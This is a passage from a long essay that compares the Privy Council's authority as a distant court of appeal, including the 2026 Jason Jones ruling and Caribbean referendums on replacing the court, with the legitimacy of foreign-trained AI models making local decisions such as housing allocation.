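The Bahamian parliament repealed its ban, and courts struck down the other seven. In six of those seven countries, national or regional judges struck down the ban without the case reaching either final court. Nation News' *EC Supreme Court rules anti-buggery law unconstitutional* (2022) reports one such ruling, from Antigua and Barbuda. Raznovich can fairly say that the Caribbean court's precedents encouraged judges in Barbados, Dominica and Saint Lucia, while the Privy Council's precedents discouraged judges elsewhere. The Washington Blade reports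 that judges dismissed challenges in Jamaica in 2023 and St Vincent in 2024. But the Antiguan judge struck down the law even though the Privy Council was her country's final court of appeal.

### Jason Jones's case

The Privy Council in London ended the ban on gay sex only in Trinidad and Tobago. Jason Jones, a gay man born in Trinidad who lives in Britain, sued the government in February 2017. Jamaica Gleaner's *Privy Council rules gay sex not a crime in Trinidad and Tobago* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that he had left the country in 1996 because of homophobic violence and discrimination. The police had not enforced the ban recently, but it still made him a criminal in law.

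Jones won in the High Court in 2018. In March 2025 a majority of the Court of Appeal ruled against him, though they agreed that the ban infringed his rights and discriminated against gay people, as Fletcher reports. They held that the savings clause protected it anyway. Travers Smith, the firm that acted for Jones, says in its *Pro Bono Spotlight* that the judges removed only the parts that went beyond the law before independence. They reduced the penalties and stopped one offence from applying to consenting women.

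According to the court's case page, *The Attorney General of Trinidad and Tobago and others v Jason Jones* (2026), the judges had to decide whether the savings clause covered the ban, whether the ban infringed Jones's rights, and, if it did, whether it was justifiable.

The savings clause was the hardest obstacle for Jones. The colonial government had banned "buggery" and "gross indecency" between men in 1925. Parliament replaced those offences in the Sexual Offences Act 1986, and the clause still protects some old laws after parliament repeals and re-enacts them. On 10 November 2026 the Privy Council unanimously held that the 1986 sections did more than re-enact the old offences with changes. Outright International's *Highest Appeal Court Strikes Down Trinidad and Tobago’s Same-Sex Criminalization Laws* (2026) explains that the judges saw them as entirely new laws, which the clause did not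 protect.

Once the clause was no longer an obstacle, the remaining issues were easier. The judges held that the ban infringed the right to private and family life, and described forming a loving relationship as "a vital interest for all human beings". The constitution allows parliament to limit rights if the limit is reasonably justifiable in a society that properly respects the individual. Lord Sales, who had dissented in the Bermuda marriage case, announced that laws criminalising private sex between consenting adults "cannot be justified".

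The government had defended the ban, with support from the Council of Evangelical Churches and the country's largest Hindu organisation, Sanatan Dharma Maha Sabha. The ban's supporters could call the ruling an imported norm, and the London judges did refer to changing attitudes in "liberal democracies", which are mostly elsewhere. But Radio Cayman's *What Jason Jones’ Victory In The UK Privy Council Means* (2026), a statement by Raznovich, points out that every Trinidadian judge who decided the case had also found the ban unjustifiable. London therefore agreed with local judges against the local government on whether the ban was justified, and it is disputed who speaks for the community.

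Distance did matter to Jones, because without the appeal to London the 2025 ruling against him would have stood. But the High Court in Port of Spain had given him the same victory eight years earlier, and the local appeal judges overturned it because of a clause that the London judges had read strictly since 2004.

### Reactions, and what the ruling changes

Jones called the result a "stunning victory" and said that courts had to act because "our politicians are so toothless". Ria Mohammed, a Caribbean human rights lawyer, asked why Trinidad and Tobago was holding on to laws that the British had abandoned long ago (CP24, *A gay sex ban is overturned in Trinidad and Tobago*, 2026). OUTBermuda, which had lost the Bermuda marriage case in the same court, said the ruling "affirms the dignity" of people who want to belong in their own country (Bernews, *OUTBermuda Applauds Privy Council Decision*,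 2026).

Bernews' *Caribbean Groups Welcome Privy Council Ruling* (2026) reports that five organisations that had intervened in the case, including Raznovich's Colours Caribbean, welcomed the result in December. But they objected that the court had kept its reading of the savings clause, which still protects colonial laws "however inhuman or degrading they may be". In 2019 a former attorney general had identified 27 laws that might discriminate on grounds of sexuality, and the groups want the government to say which remain in force. They also expect the ruling to be influential in Grenada, Jamaica and St Vincent, though it does not change the law there. Global Voices' *A push for constitutional reform in Trinidad & Tobago* (2025) reports that the Law Association of Trinidad and Tobago had criticised the clause before the ruling, noting that it protects laws on matters as varied as loitering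 and sedition.

The ruling changes the balance of the argument in Counsel. Raznovich had written that no Privy Council decision had ever advanced gay rights in the Caribbean, which is no longer true. The accusation that British judges try to please Caribbean governments also looks weaker, since this government lost. Roe and O'Kola had argued that many bans people call colonial are homegrown, such as Saint Lucia's, which its own parliament passed in 2005 and extended to women. The Trinidad case depended on much the same point.

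But the result also supports Raznovich's main complaint about the savings clause. Jones won because parliament had written a new law in 1986. If it had kept the 1925 offences unchanged, he would probably have lost under *Matthew* and *Chandler*, however unjust the ban. A government that wants to keep a discriminatory colonial law therefore has a reason not to amend or replace it.

Raznovich had also suggested that British judges consider refusing to hear Trinidadian appeals, just as they had stopped sitting in Hong Kong in 2022. If they had withdrawn before July 2026, Jones would not have had the hearing he won. The two sides also disagree about whether voters' consent can justify keeping a British court, and the ruling does not settle that question.

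### Māori and the loss of the appeal

When New Zealand proposed to end appeals to London, many of the Māori who responded opposed the change. Some saw the right to appeal as part of their relationship with the British Crown under the Treaty of Waitangi. Others trusted London more than the courts and politicians in Wellington.

Māori had some reason to trust the Privy Council. In 1901 it held that New Zealand's courts could examine Māori claims to land under customary law, which local judges had refused to do. But in 1941 it ruled that Māori could enforce rights under the Treaty of Waitangi in court only if parliament had put those rights in a statute.

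In June 2003 New Zealand's own Court of Appeal held that Māori could seek recognition of customary title to the foreshore and seabed. The government announced within days that it would legislate, and parliament overrode the decision in 2004. New Zealand's courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, and neither could the Privy Council when it heard the country's appeals. The power to override a decider makes the decider accountable to the majority, but it can also leave a minority unprotected, whether the judges sit in Wellington or London.

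### Whom a foreign-trained model would protect

A gay couple on the housing list might well do better with a foreign-trained model than with a hostile local panel. Both the Chinese and the American models that Haslett and colleagues tested were more willing than Chinese respondents to justify homosexuality. Such a model might count a same-sex partner as family without being told to.

But the same model might not count the cousin, which would put extended families at a disadvantage. Those families may also be a minority, as Inez Moore's was in East Cleveland. A model's effect on groups its makers have never heard of is even harder to predict. If a surname marks someone as a member of a despised clan, the model might ignore the name, which would help, or it might have learned the prejudice from local writing in its training data.

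The protection is also a weak safeguard because a model's judgment can change with the wording of its instructions or the language of the case. Nguyen and Ahmad found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer about homosexuality under most rewordings of the instructions. Phutane and Vashistha found that the models they tested judged prejudiced comments about disabled people more leniently when the comments were in Hindi.

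A bigger difference between the model and the court is that the model, even if its values are foreign, lacks the independence that made a foreign court useful to unpopular people. Trinidad and Tobago's government could not tell the judges in London how to rule, whereas a housing authority writes its model's instructions. If it writes "count only married couples", a capable model will usually comply. An instruction to apply existing policy regardless of the model's own guidelines would work much like a savings clause.

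A supplier could restore some of that independence by making its models refuse discriminatory instructions. It would be acting rather like the Privy Council, deciding which local rules to enforce. The gay couple would depend on the supplier keeping that policy even if a large customer or the supplier's own government wanted it changed. A supplier that protects them may also have no policy on clans or cousins.

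An independent local body, such as an ombudsman, could test for discrimination by changing one detail at a time in closed files, such as a partner's sex or an applicant's surname, and checking whether the household moved on the list. People who work with unpopular groups locally should choose the details, because a supplier would probably start with the groups it knows from home. The body should run each file through the model with and without the authority's instructions. If gay couples fell down the list only when the model had the instructions, the discrimination would come from the authority. Changing the model would then do little for the couples, who would need a court that could rule against the authority.

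## Whether people judge the decider or the decision: votes, polls and experiments

Caribbean governments fought the Privy Council over hanging for years, but the voters who got a chance to replace the court kept it, in St Vincent and the Grenadines in 2009, Grenada in 2016 and 2018, and Antigua and Barbuda in 2018. Many people in the region disliked the court's best-known rulings, but it isn't clear that the voters were judging either its rulings or the court itself. Their votes therefore may not show that they accepted a distant decider. Experiments on AI have a similar problem, because people who object to an automated decision may be objecting to the machine, the result or the lack of an appeal.

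### Four votes to keep London

All three constitutions require two-thirds of the votes cast for such a change. O'Brien attributes this threshold to British officials who regarded these countries' independence leaders as "firebrands". Replacing the Privy Council never won a simple majority, so the threshold didn't decide any of the votes on the court. The St Vincent totals below come from ben-David (2018), a columnist on the Vincentian site iWitness News; the Grenada totals come from ConstitutionNet's *Grenada, Antigua and Barbuda vote to keep Privy Council* (2018); and the Antigua and Barbuda totals come from The Round Table.

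| Vote | To replace the Privy Council | To keep it | Share for replacing it | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| St Vincent, 2009 | 22,646 | 29,167 | 43.7% | 53% |
| Grenada, 2018 | 9,846 | 12,133 | 44.8% | 28% |
| Antigua and Barbuda, 2018 | 8,509 | 9,234 | 48.0% | 34% |

ben-David puts support in Grenada's earlier vote, in 2016, at 43%.

The vote in St Vincent is poor evidence of what people thought about the court, because the court was one item in a whole new constitution. According to the Organization of American States' *Final Report Electoral Observation Mission to the Referendum on Constitutional Reform* (2010), the draft also replaced the Queen with a president, changed how people elected parliament, confirmed that the death penalty was legal and defined marriage as between a man and a woman. Vincentians who wanted Caribbean judges but disliked the rest could not vote on them separately.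 Stabroek News' *Vincentians reject new constitution* reported at the time that the opposition urged people to vote no because the draft left the prime minister too much power.

Grenadians voted on the court as a separate question in 2016, alongside six other proposed changes, including term limits for prime ministers and a guarantee of gender equality. None of the seven reached a two-thirds majority, according to I-CONnect's *Developments in the Commonwealth Caribbean*. The pollster Peter Wickham (2018), in *Another perspective on the failed referenda*, adds that most voters on the island of Carriacou rejected a change that would have put their island's name on their passports, a result that loyalty to London is unlikely to explain. O'Brien counts eight referendums that Caribbean constitutions have required since independence, including the two in 2018. Only one passed, in Guyana in 1978,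 and many people suspect that the ruling party rigged it.

The 2018 votes are better evidence because they focused on the court. But the four countries that had joined the Caribbean Court of Justice by then had all done so without a referendum, so nobody knows how their voters would have answered. Wickham treats Barbados's 2018 election as "a referendum of sorts" because the losing party had offered to withdraw from the Caribbean court, but people choose a government for many reasons.

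### Trust in London or distrust at home

Some people prefer the Privy Council because it is far away. Global Voices' *The Caribbean Court of Justice loses again* quotes Mark Wignall, a Jamaican who would have voted against the regional court. He trusted British judges "because dem way ova dey so" (because they are way over there), whereas he thought judges in the region knew each other and formed factions. He did not think the British judges were better lawyers.

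This argument from distance rests more on distrust of local judges than on anything British judges have done. Somebody who reasons this way would presumably accept judges from Canada or Norway too. ben-David thinks such distrust explains the results, and describes people's deep contempt for Caribbean police, parties, lawyers and courts, based on their own experience and that of those around them. Clyde Williams, a Jamaican lawyer, said on the radio that people think the powerful can get a judge to favour them with a phone call.

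A foreign-trained model could win acceptance in the same way, from applicants who distrust their councillors more than they trust the model.

Some of the distrust of the Caribbean court rested on false beliefs. An independent commission appoints its judges and a trust fund pays for the court, but Sanders, Antigua and Barbuda's ambassador to the United States, complained that opponents had told voters that politicians appoint and pay the judges. People who believed this may still have sincerely accepted the Privy Council, but if their acceptance depended on that belief, it may not survive a correction.

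### Party rivalry and low interest

O'Brien blames party rivalry more than any objection to the Caribbean court. Grenada's opposition supported the change until shortly before the 2018 vote, then told people to vote no. Sanders thought the opposition in both countries wanted "to give the governing party a bloody nose".

ben-David objects that the governing party in Grenada had won 59% of the vote that year, so if people had simply followed their party, the change would have had a comfortable majority. That doesn't follow when so few people vote. Suppose every government supporter who turned out voted yes and every opposition supporter who turned out voted no. With the country split 59 to 41, the opposition's supporters would have had to be about 1.8 times as likely to vote to produce the actual result. That is quite possible if one side was angry and the other was bored. The totals can't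 distinguish a party vote of this kind from one in which many government supporters wanted to keep London.

Antigua and Barbuda fits the party explanation less well. The Round Table reports that its main opposition party told supporters to vote with their conscience, although Sanders accused opposition leaders of only pretending to be neutral. The change lost, though more narrowly than in Grenada, even though the government had also won about 59% in that year's election. Sanders points out that support reached 63% only in the prime minister's constituency and blames the rest of the governing party for not campaigning. But an unusually loyal constituency would have produced the same figure, so this doesn't show that more campaigning would have worked.

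The best-supported explanation is lack of interest. Of Grenada's 79,410 registered voters, about 12% voted to leave the Privy Council, 15% voted to keep it, and the rest did not vote. Wickham calculates that turnout in Caribbean referendums has averaged 38%, and argues that low interest gives an opposition party its chance, since a few thousand motivated people can decide the result. A reader who had voted yes replied to Sanders that non-voters didn't care, because only four or five cases had gone to London in five years.

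Either party rivalry or distrust of local institutions could explain why those who voted leaned towards London, and both probably contributed. Lack of interest doesn't explain it. Voters generally seem to have judged the alternative court and the politicians recommending it, and nobody in these accounts claims that they were weighing up the Privy Council's judgments.

### What Jamaicans told pollsters

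Jamaica has not held a referendum on replacing the Privy Council with the Caribbean court, but pollsters have asked about it repeatedly. *CCJ appeal* (Campbell, 2023) reported that in a September 2023 poll of 1,010 adults, 58.9% wanted the change, 23% wanted to keep the Privy Council and 18.1% were unsure or had no opinion. This looks like a clear rejection of London, though the same level of support would have failed Grenada's two-thirds test.

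In early 2025, the same pollster asked 1,201 registered voters how they would vote in a referendum on adopting the Caribbean court. *More J'cans support combining CCJ adoption with republic push* (Francis, 2025) reported that 32% would vote for it and 20% against, while 38% were unsure and 10% did not care. Among people with a preference, support fell from 72% in 2023 to 62%. The share with no preference changed more, rising from less than a fifth to almost half.

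Jamaicans may not have changed their minds between the two polls. The first asked which court the country should have, while the second asked how people would vote, which may have made them think about parties, campaigns and what else might be on the ballot. The second poll also covered only registered voters. A 2024 poll asked a third question, what Jamaica should do first. In that poll, 39% favored removing both the monarch and the Privy Council, 34% favored removing only the monarch, and 5% favored starting with the court.

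Jamaicans' answers also didn't divide neatly by party. In the 2025 poll, supporters of both main parties leaned towards adopting the Caribbean court at the same time as becoming a republic (Radio Jamaica News' *More support for CCJ and Republic status in a single phase*), although the parties' leaders disagreed about this. Party loyalty may influence people only once a campaign begins. That would help to explain why the court won only 48% of the vote in Antigua and Barbuda two years after an October 2016 poll there found a majority for it (Jamaica Observer's *Opinion poll finds people in Antigua ‘marginally’ in support of CCJ* (2016)).

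None of the Jamaican poll questions offered the option of a final court in Jamaica, which the government now favours. Some people who said "keep the Privy Council" in 2023 may have meant that they didn't want the Caribbean court. Others may have wanted to keep the Privy Council so that Jamaica could use it against Britain. The lawyer Frank Phipps warned that Jamaica would lose a legal route to reparations for slavery if it left, because an 1833 British statute lets the monarch refer matters to the Privy Council.

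The same ambiguity arose again in 2026, when a dispute at the Caribbean court led to calls online to stay with the London court. Jackson (2026), who runs the campaign group Jamaicans for Justice, asked whether people were really comparing the two courts or expressing "our lingering distrust of our capacity to govern ourselves".

### AI in tax, welfare and bail

An experiment can separate explanations that a referendum mixes together, because the researcher can change one thing at a time. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, did this with 1,198 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant read three short descriptions of a government service, one on taxes, one on welfare benefits and one on assessing the risk of releasing somebody on bail. At random, the description had human officials doing the work or an AI system doing it with clear benefits.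 Other versions described the AI's benefits and then added one of three warnings:

- the government would come to depend on the system and lose its own expertise
- people might not be able to challenge the system's decisions fully
- nobody could properly see how the system reached its decisions

The warnings closely match three of the powers in the accountability claim: leaving, challenging a decision and knowing the reasons for it.

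Hearing only about the benefits of government using AI raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but it also lowered people's sense of control by 0.36 points. People can therefore think that a government works better with AI and still feel that they have lost some control, so good performance alone may not settle the matter.

Adding any of the warnings reversed the gain in trust, leaving trust lower than for human officials. The average score for feeling a loss of control rose from 4.14 with human officials to between 5.36 and 5.43, and about two-thirds of participants wanted the state to use less AI. The results were similar for taxes, welfare and bail.

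This is good evidence that acceptance depends on more than efficiency. It is weaker evidence that people care about these three powers specifically, because all three warnings had nearly the same effect, and people might have reacted the same way to any serious criticism of the system. In a pilot with 301 people, each warning changed the belief it was meant to change. For example, those who read that AI decisions were hard to challenge became less confident that they could challenge unfair treatment by the state. This shows that they understood the warning, but not that it was the reason for their lower trust. The version with human officials carried no warning, and a caseworker whose decisions nobody could appeal might have scored just as badly.

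Wuttke and colleagues predict that people could welcome the early benefits of AI in government, then turn against it as they learn about the drawbacks. Their participants learned about both in a few minutes, so the experiment can't show how living with such a system for ten years would change people's views.

### Results, reasons and human review

None of those participants received a decision about themselves. A household that gets a flat will probably be content with almost any decider, so the hard test is whether those who lose out still accept the outcome as fair. Political scientists call this "losers' consent". Fulay (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested it by showing 181 people policy decisions that went against their stated preferences. An AI interviewer had collected personal experiences of the policy topics, and an interactive display showed these next to the predicted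 support for each policy. People who used the display rated the decisions as more legitimate and said they understood others' views better.

So people can become more willing to accept a result they dislike even if it doesn't change, which fits Tyler's findings about procedure. But everybody in the experiment lost, so it can't show how much winning would have mattered. The display also conveyed other citizens' experiences, whereas an explanation from a housing model would mostly describe the model's criteria.

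Explanations of that more ordinary kind have had mixed results. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes a 2024 study in which more detailed explanations made automated decisions seem fairer but didn't make people more willing to use the system again. An authority that measured only perceived fairness would have missed the second result.

The review also covers Starke and Lünich's 2020 German experiment on human review. Participants considered AI less legitimate than human decision-makers in public administration. They objected less when AI supported officials and consistently rejected it when it decided alone. Models have improved greatly since then, which may have changed opinions about their competence. But if people want a human because they want somebody to hold accountable, better models won't remove the objection.

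Enthusiasm for AI decision-making can also vary with a person's job. In a 2020 survey covering 142 countries, 47% of business and government executives were enthusiastic about it, compared with 35% of manufacturing and service workers. The people who buy such systems for a housing authority are likely to resemble the executives more than the applicants do.

### An American chatbot and a Chinese one

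Unlike these experiments, *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026) told people where the AI supposedly came from. In April 2026, the study had 403 American adults debate a chatbot introduced either as DiscoveryAI, from an American company, or as ZhengheAI, from a Chinese one. Both were OpenAI's GPT-4o. Half of the participants debated whether national security requires some government surveillance, and half debated whether social media makes people stupid. The chatbot always argued against the participant's opening position.

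Before the debate, the researchers measured trust in the chatbot. Trust in its competence was the same under both labels, but trust in its good intentions and honesty was 0.26 standard deviations lower under the Chinese label. This is a small gap. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one from the American-label group would report more of this second kind of trust about 57% of the time.

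The debate then moved people about ten points towards the chatbot's side on a scale from 0 to 100, and the label made no detectable difference. Afterwards, people rated the two versions about equally objective. They had judged the speaker before the conversation and, once it began, responded mainly to the arguments. But the evidence that the label made no difference was much weaker for surveillance, the political topic, than for social media.

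This result doesn't transfer easily to a housing list. People can be persuaded by an argument from someone they don't trust because they can check it themselves, but a housing applicant can't check a ranking in the same way and has to live with it. Americans judging a rival's chatbot are also in a different position from Kenyans or Jamaicans judging an American one, and some of the lower trust may reflect hostility to China more than wariness of foreigners in general. The model was the same under both labels, so the experiment tested the effect of a foreign name but not of foreign norms.

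*Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (2026) examines the question outside the United States, among people in China who use DeepSeek and ChatGPT. But these people chose their chatbots, unlike an applicant, who doesn't choose the housing authority's model.

### An experiment that would separate the claims

A better test would give people the same decision and vary what they know about the decider. Suppose residents of a Kenyan or Jamaican city read a housing decision that doesn't count an unemployed cousin as a dependant. The wording of the decision never changes, but the researcher independently varies three facts about the model behind it:

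1. **Origin:** a company in the participant's own country built it, or an American company did.
2. **Accuracy:** it agreed with a panel of local residents in 95 of 100 test cases, or in 80.
3. **Appeal:** an official will look at the household afresh if the applicant asks, or the decision is final.

This makes eight versions. Participants would then say whether the decision was fair and whether the model should have made it, since the two answers may differ. They could also choose whether the city should keep the model or pay a little more for a local panel, a question they are less likely to answer out of politeness.

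Each of the three positions on the right to decide implies a different result. If people accept the competence defence, accuracy should matter most, and origin should hardly matter once they know the accuracy. If they agree with McIntosh, they should prefer the local model even when the foreign one is more accurate and offers an appeal. If they care mainly about accountability, the appeal should matter most and should also shrink the gap between the foreign and local models. A smaller gap would suggest that people dislike foreign models largely because they expect to have no control over them.

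The effect of an appeal on the gap between foreign and local models would take the most participants to detect. If origin had an effect as large as the trust gap that Liu and colleagues found, a study would need about 460 people for the usual 80% chance of detecting it. It would need about 1,900 to test whether an appeal removes that gap entirely, and about 7,400 to test whether an appeal halves it. A small study could easily conclude that appeals make no difference to attitudes towards foreign models when they make a substantial difference.

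The researcher should also vary the result, so that half the participants read about a household that got a home. If people object to the foreign model only when it refuses someone, they are mostly judging the decision. Two more versions could separate the company's nationality from the norms in its model. One would describe a local company that used American raters, and the other an American company that used local raters. If participants preferred the American company, that would suggest they care more about whose norms the model follows than about who sells it.

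Even a perfect version of this experiment would measure only acceptance, not the right to decide.

### Why silence and heavy use prove little

A housing authority is unlikely to run such an experiment and may instead point out that few applicants have complained. But some applicants won't know that a model ranked them, others won't know that it ignored their cousin, and others may not want to annoy the authority they depend on for a home. Ben-David notes that people fail to vote out of apathy, indifference or satisfaction, and only satisfaction resembles acceptance. In Grenada, 72% of voters stayed at home, and either side could have claimed their support.

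Use is also a poor measure of acceptance when people have no alternative. Trinidadians use the Privy Council heavily, but a litigant who has lost in the local courts has nowhere else to appeal. We can't tell from Jason Jones's case there whether he thought British judges should have the last word. People can also use something they don't trust, as did the Americans who changed their minds after arguing with a chatbot whose intentions they doubted.

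Complaints can mislead in the other direction, because the loudest critics of a decider may be few. New Zealand's judges protested bitterly in 1903, but the public barely responded a century later when the government asked whether to end the appeals.

The authority could learn more by giving some applicants a real choice. It could pick 500 at random, explain who built the model and how it treats relatives, and let each household choose whether the model or a panel of residents ranks it, with the same wait either way. Households would have to choose before anyone knew the results. Some weeks after the results, the authority could ask those who missed out whether they would choose the same decider again.

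## Whether local adaptation or local replacement is enough

Offering applicants a choice between the foreign-trained model and a panel of residents leaves out other options. The supplier could involve local people in building the model, or let the authority change more of what the model does. The authority could also buy a model built closer to home. Britain and its former colonies tried a version of each with the Privy Council. Colonial judges joined the bench, the court came to accept that the common law could differ from place to place, and several Caribbean states replaced the court.

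### Colonial judges

The Act that set up the court in 1833 let two former judges from India or the colonies, Britons who had served abroad, attend its hearings and advise but not vote. Senior colonial judges could sit as full members from 1895, and the first ones, from Canada, the Cape Colony and South Australia, joined in 1897. They could seldom attend because they had courts to run thousands of miles away. Ameer Ali had retired to England, so after his appointment in 1909 he could sit regularly until his death in 1928.

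Ameer Ali's presence on the court made a difference. In 1921 the court heard *Vidya Varuthi v Balusami*, about a Hindu monastery's land, which its head had leased out permanently. British judges had got used to treating the heads of monasteries and the managers of Muslim endowments as trustees, who in English law own the property they look after. In his judgment, Ameer Ali explained that neither Hindu nor Muslim law made the manager an owner, and the court decided the case on that basis. He had recognised the mistake that caused the trouble in *Abul Fata*, where the court read English ideas into an Indian endowment.

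But he could correct it only because his colleagues agreed, and the court was still following *Abul Fata* in 1951. His appointment made the court more competent and partly met the membership claim, but it did not make the court more accountable, because Britain had chosen him.

### Local raters and public input

A supplier that hires local raters does something similar, but a rater has much less influence than a judge. Suppose 90% of Jamaican raters prefer an answer that counts the unemployed cousin, compared with 20% of raters elsewhere, and Jamaicans make 5% of the comparisons. Counting her then wins only 23.5% of all comparisons, so a model trained on the whole pool will probably leave her out. Jamaicans would have to make about 43% of the comparisons for counting her to win a majority. The supplier could instead train a separate version on Jamaican ratings alone, if it thought the Jamaican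 market justified the expense.

Raters can also choose only between the answers that a model offers them. If every answer ignores the cousin, no rater can reward one that takes her into account. In a 2025 study led by researchers at Meta, Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models did.

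People have more influence if they help to write the rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project tried this with about 1,000 American adults in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. The participants proposed 1,127 rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on them, and the organisers turned the widely supported ones into a "constitution". About half of its ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution.

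Anthropic then trained one small model on the public's rules and another on the company's. The two did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and their answers had similar political leanings. The model trained on the public's rules showed less bias in all nine social categories the researchers tested, with the largest differences on disability and physical appearance. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models.

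Public input can therefore change how a model behaves. Everyone involved in the experiment was American, however, so it provides little evidence about foreign norms. In 2025, OpenAI asked over 1,000 people in various countries to rank its models' answers and compared their views with its Model Spec. They mostly agreed with the document. The company revised some passages in response to the disagreements and postponed or rejected other suggestions. But a thousand people spread around the world can't include many Kenyans or Jamaicans, so a norm that is common in Nairobi and rare elsewhere would hardly show up in the results.

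In both exercises the company decided whom to ask and which answers to adopt. Public input was therefore much like Ameer Ali's appointment, in that the people consulted could inform the decider but couldn't insist on anything. A housing authority could do better by consulting residents itself and writing their answer about cousins into the model's instructions, because it would not need the supplier's agreement.

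### When the Privy Council let local law differ

For a long time the Privy Council wanted English law to be the same everywhere. In *Trimble v Hill* (1879) it told colonial courts to follow the English Court of Appeal when they interpreted statutes similar to English ones.

By 1996 the Privy Council had changed its mind. A man named Hamlin had a house built in Invercargill, New Zealand, and the city council's inspector failed to notice that the foundations were defective. England's highest court had ruled in 1990 that councils did not have to pay for losses like his. New Zealand's courts held the city council liable because homeowners there relied on council inspections. The Privy Council upheld that decision, reasoning that New Zealand's courts were better placed to know what New Zealanders expected of their councils.

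Accepting local differences is a good answer to the complaint that distant judges don't understand local conditions, but it came too late to preserve New Zealand's right of appeal to London. New Zealand's parliament voted to end that right seven years later. Accepting local differences also didn't satisfy people who wanted final decisions to be made locally, because the judges in London still decided which differences to accept.

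### What the developers refuse to adapt

AI developers now draw similar lines. OpenAI's *Our approach to localization* says that the company is exploring pilot projects with several countries, but that the rules in its Model Spec apply wherever it deploys its models and limit what can change. It also promises to be open about any changes. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says the company will never allow uses that facilitate the most serious harms, such as crimes against humanity. Within these "red lines", localisation may change the default guidelines but not the firmer rules, except where local law requires it.

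The exception for local law gives a parliament more power over the model than a customer has. Jamaica's legislators could require something that a Jamaican housing authority could not, which fits the idea that a community should act through its own institutions. The exception could also help a government censor its critics, up to the point where the red lines apply.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues against having models judge every instruction by the company's view of what is good for society, on the grounds that the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The judges who left same-sex marriage to Bermuda's legislature were similarly reluctant to take over a local decision. But OpenAI also makes a moral judgement when it chooses its red lines, even if few people would object to a ban on helping with genocide. OpenAI also promises never to use its own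 hidden instructions to make ChatGPT less objective. That promise covers only its own products, so it wouldn't protect applicants from instructions written by a housing authority's contractor.

Anthropic relies less on a list of what countries may change. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), it asks its Claude models to have good values and still be excellent at their job, as a person can. It also tells them to be wary of flattening the world's diversity. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that a few limits are absolute, including a ban on helping to make biological weapons. Infinity Compliance's *Anthropic is training Claude to disagree* quotes the company as calling the constitution "the final authority" and saying that any other training or instruction should be consistent with it.

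A conscientious British judge in a colonial court also had good personal values, but they were British values, which limits the appeal of comparing the model to a good employee. Instructing the model to respect diversity will help only if it recognises when a question has more than one reasonable answer.

Neither company's absolute limits concern the meaning of "dependant", so the authority can define it. This satisfies more of the membership claim than hiring local raters does, because the community writes part of the rule itself. But the supplier still sets those limits and can change them without the community's consent.

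Some of what companies call local has nothing to do with norms. Open Magazine's *The Indianisation of Anthropic* reports that Claude will run on Amazon's servers inside India. This matters to banks and government agencies that need their data processed there, but it won't change the model's values. Local servers wouldn't guarantee access either, since the American order of June 2026 covered foreign nationals wherever they were. OpenAI's programme for partner governments also has them commit to invest in its American data centres, and OpenAI discusses such partnerships with US export-control officials.

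### A court with its own money

Caribbean states that wanted more control than this had to build a new court. Many people who favoured keeping the Privy Council feared that politicians would choose the new court's judges to preserve the death penalty, that governments would underfund the court, and that good lawyers would not want to join it. Barnett (2026) recalls in *Selecting Jamaica’s final court of appeal* that the region's lawyers pressed for safeguards against all three.

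An independent commission, which includes nominees of the bar, invites applications and appoints the court's judges. Heads of government formally confirm the court's president, but they have agreed to accept whomever the commission chooses. A US$100 million trust fund pays for the court, so no government can punish it by cutting its budget. *The Caribbean Court of Justice explained* (Comissiong, 2026) lists bar associations, accountants, trade unions and the University of the West Indies among the bodies that supply the fund's trustees. Comissiong, who is Barbados's ambassador to the Caribbean Community, the regional bloc, and an enthusiastic supporter of the court, also points out that it travels to hear cases and has had judges from Britain, Canada and Nigeria.

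The court therefore satisfies the membership claim by putting Caribbean institutions in charge of choosing its judges, rather than by having only Caribbean judges. This also makes it more accountable to the region than the Privy Council, although no single country controls it.

### Models built closer to home

Governments have begun to pay for AI models of their own, and the suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 gave them another reason, as Whitford, Patel and Newman (2026), in *US embargo reignites global sovereign AI push after Anthropic models shut down*, report. How local these models are varies a great deal. SEA-LION serves Southeast Asia and Apertus is Swiss:

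| | SEA-LION (version of November 2025) | Apertus (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | AI Singapore, a government-funded programme | Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre |
| Base model | Qwen3-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba | None; the builders started from scratch |
| Training text | Over 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text, added to Alibaba's | 15 trillion tokens in over 1,000 languages |
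| Control | Anyone can download and run it | Anyone can download and run it, and inspect how it was trained |

Alibaba had already trained its model on about 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), so AI Singapore's addition was roughly 0.3% of the total. The extra text evidently helped, since this version of SEA-LION ranked first on its release among open models of up to 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on a set of tests in Southeast Asian languages. AI Singapore runs those tests itself, and most of them measure language skill more than agreement with local norms.

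One part of the test set does deal with norms. Filipinos wrote 150 questions about common situations in the Philippines. When the researchers published the questions in 2024, native speakers got 89% right and the best model got 46%. Newer models probably do better, but the gap shows that a model can write good Filipino and still give advice that Filipinos would find odd.

Apertus is more deeply local because its builders controlled the whole process and wrote a "Swiss AI Charter", based on values such as neutrality and consensus, for questions on which people disagree. An AI model rather than Swiss raters then scored its answers against the charter. Independence also meant weaker performance, as Apertus roughly matched the open models that Meta had released a year earlier. That might not matter for ranking households.

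Neither model is proof that building a model locally gives it local norms, and the tests of Chinese companies' models and of models built for Arabic, Russian and Hindi speakers found little sign that it does. The clearest gain is control, because an authority can run either model itself. But an authority in Jakarta that used SEA-LION would still be using a model whose rules and training were decided in Singapore.

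A national model starts falling behind as soon as its builders release it, so it needs replacing more often than a court needs new judges. A region that couldn't afford those replacements could use a trust fund like the Caribbean court's for something cheaper, a permanent, independent body that tests everybody else's models.

### The judges fall out

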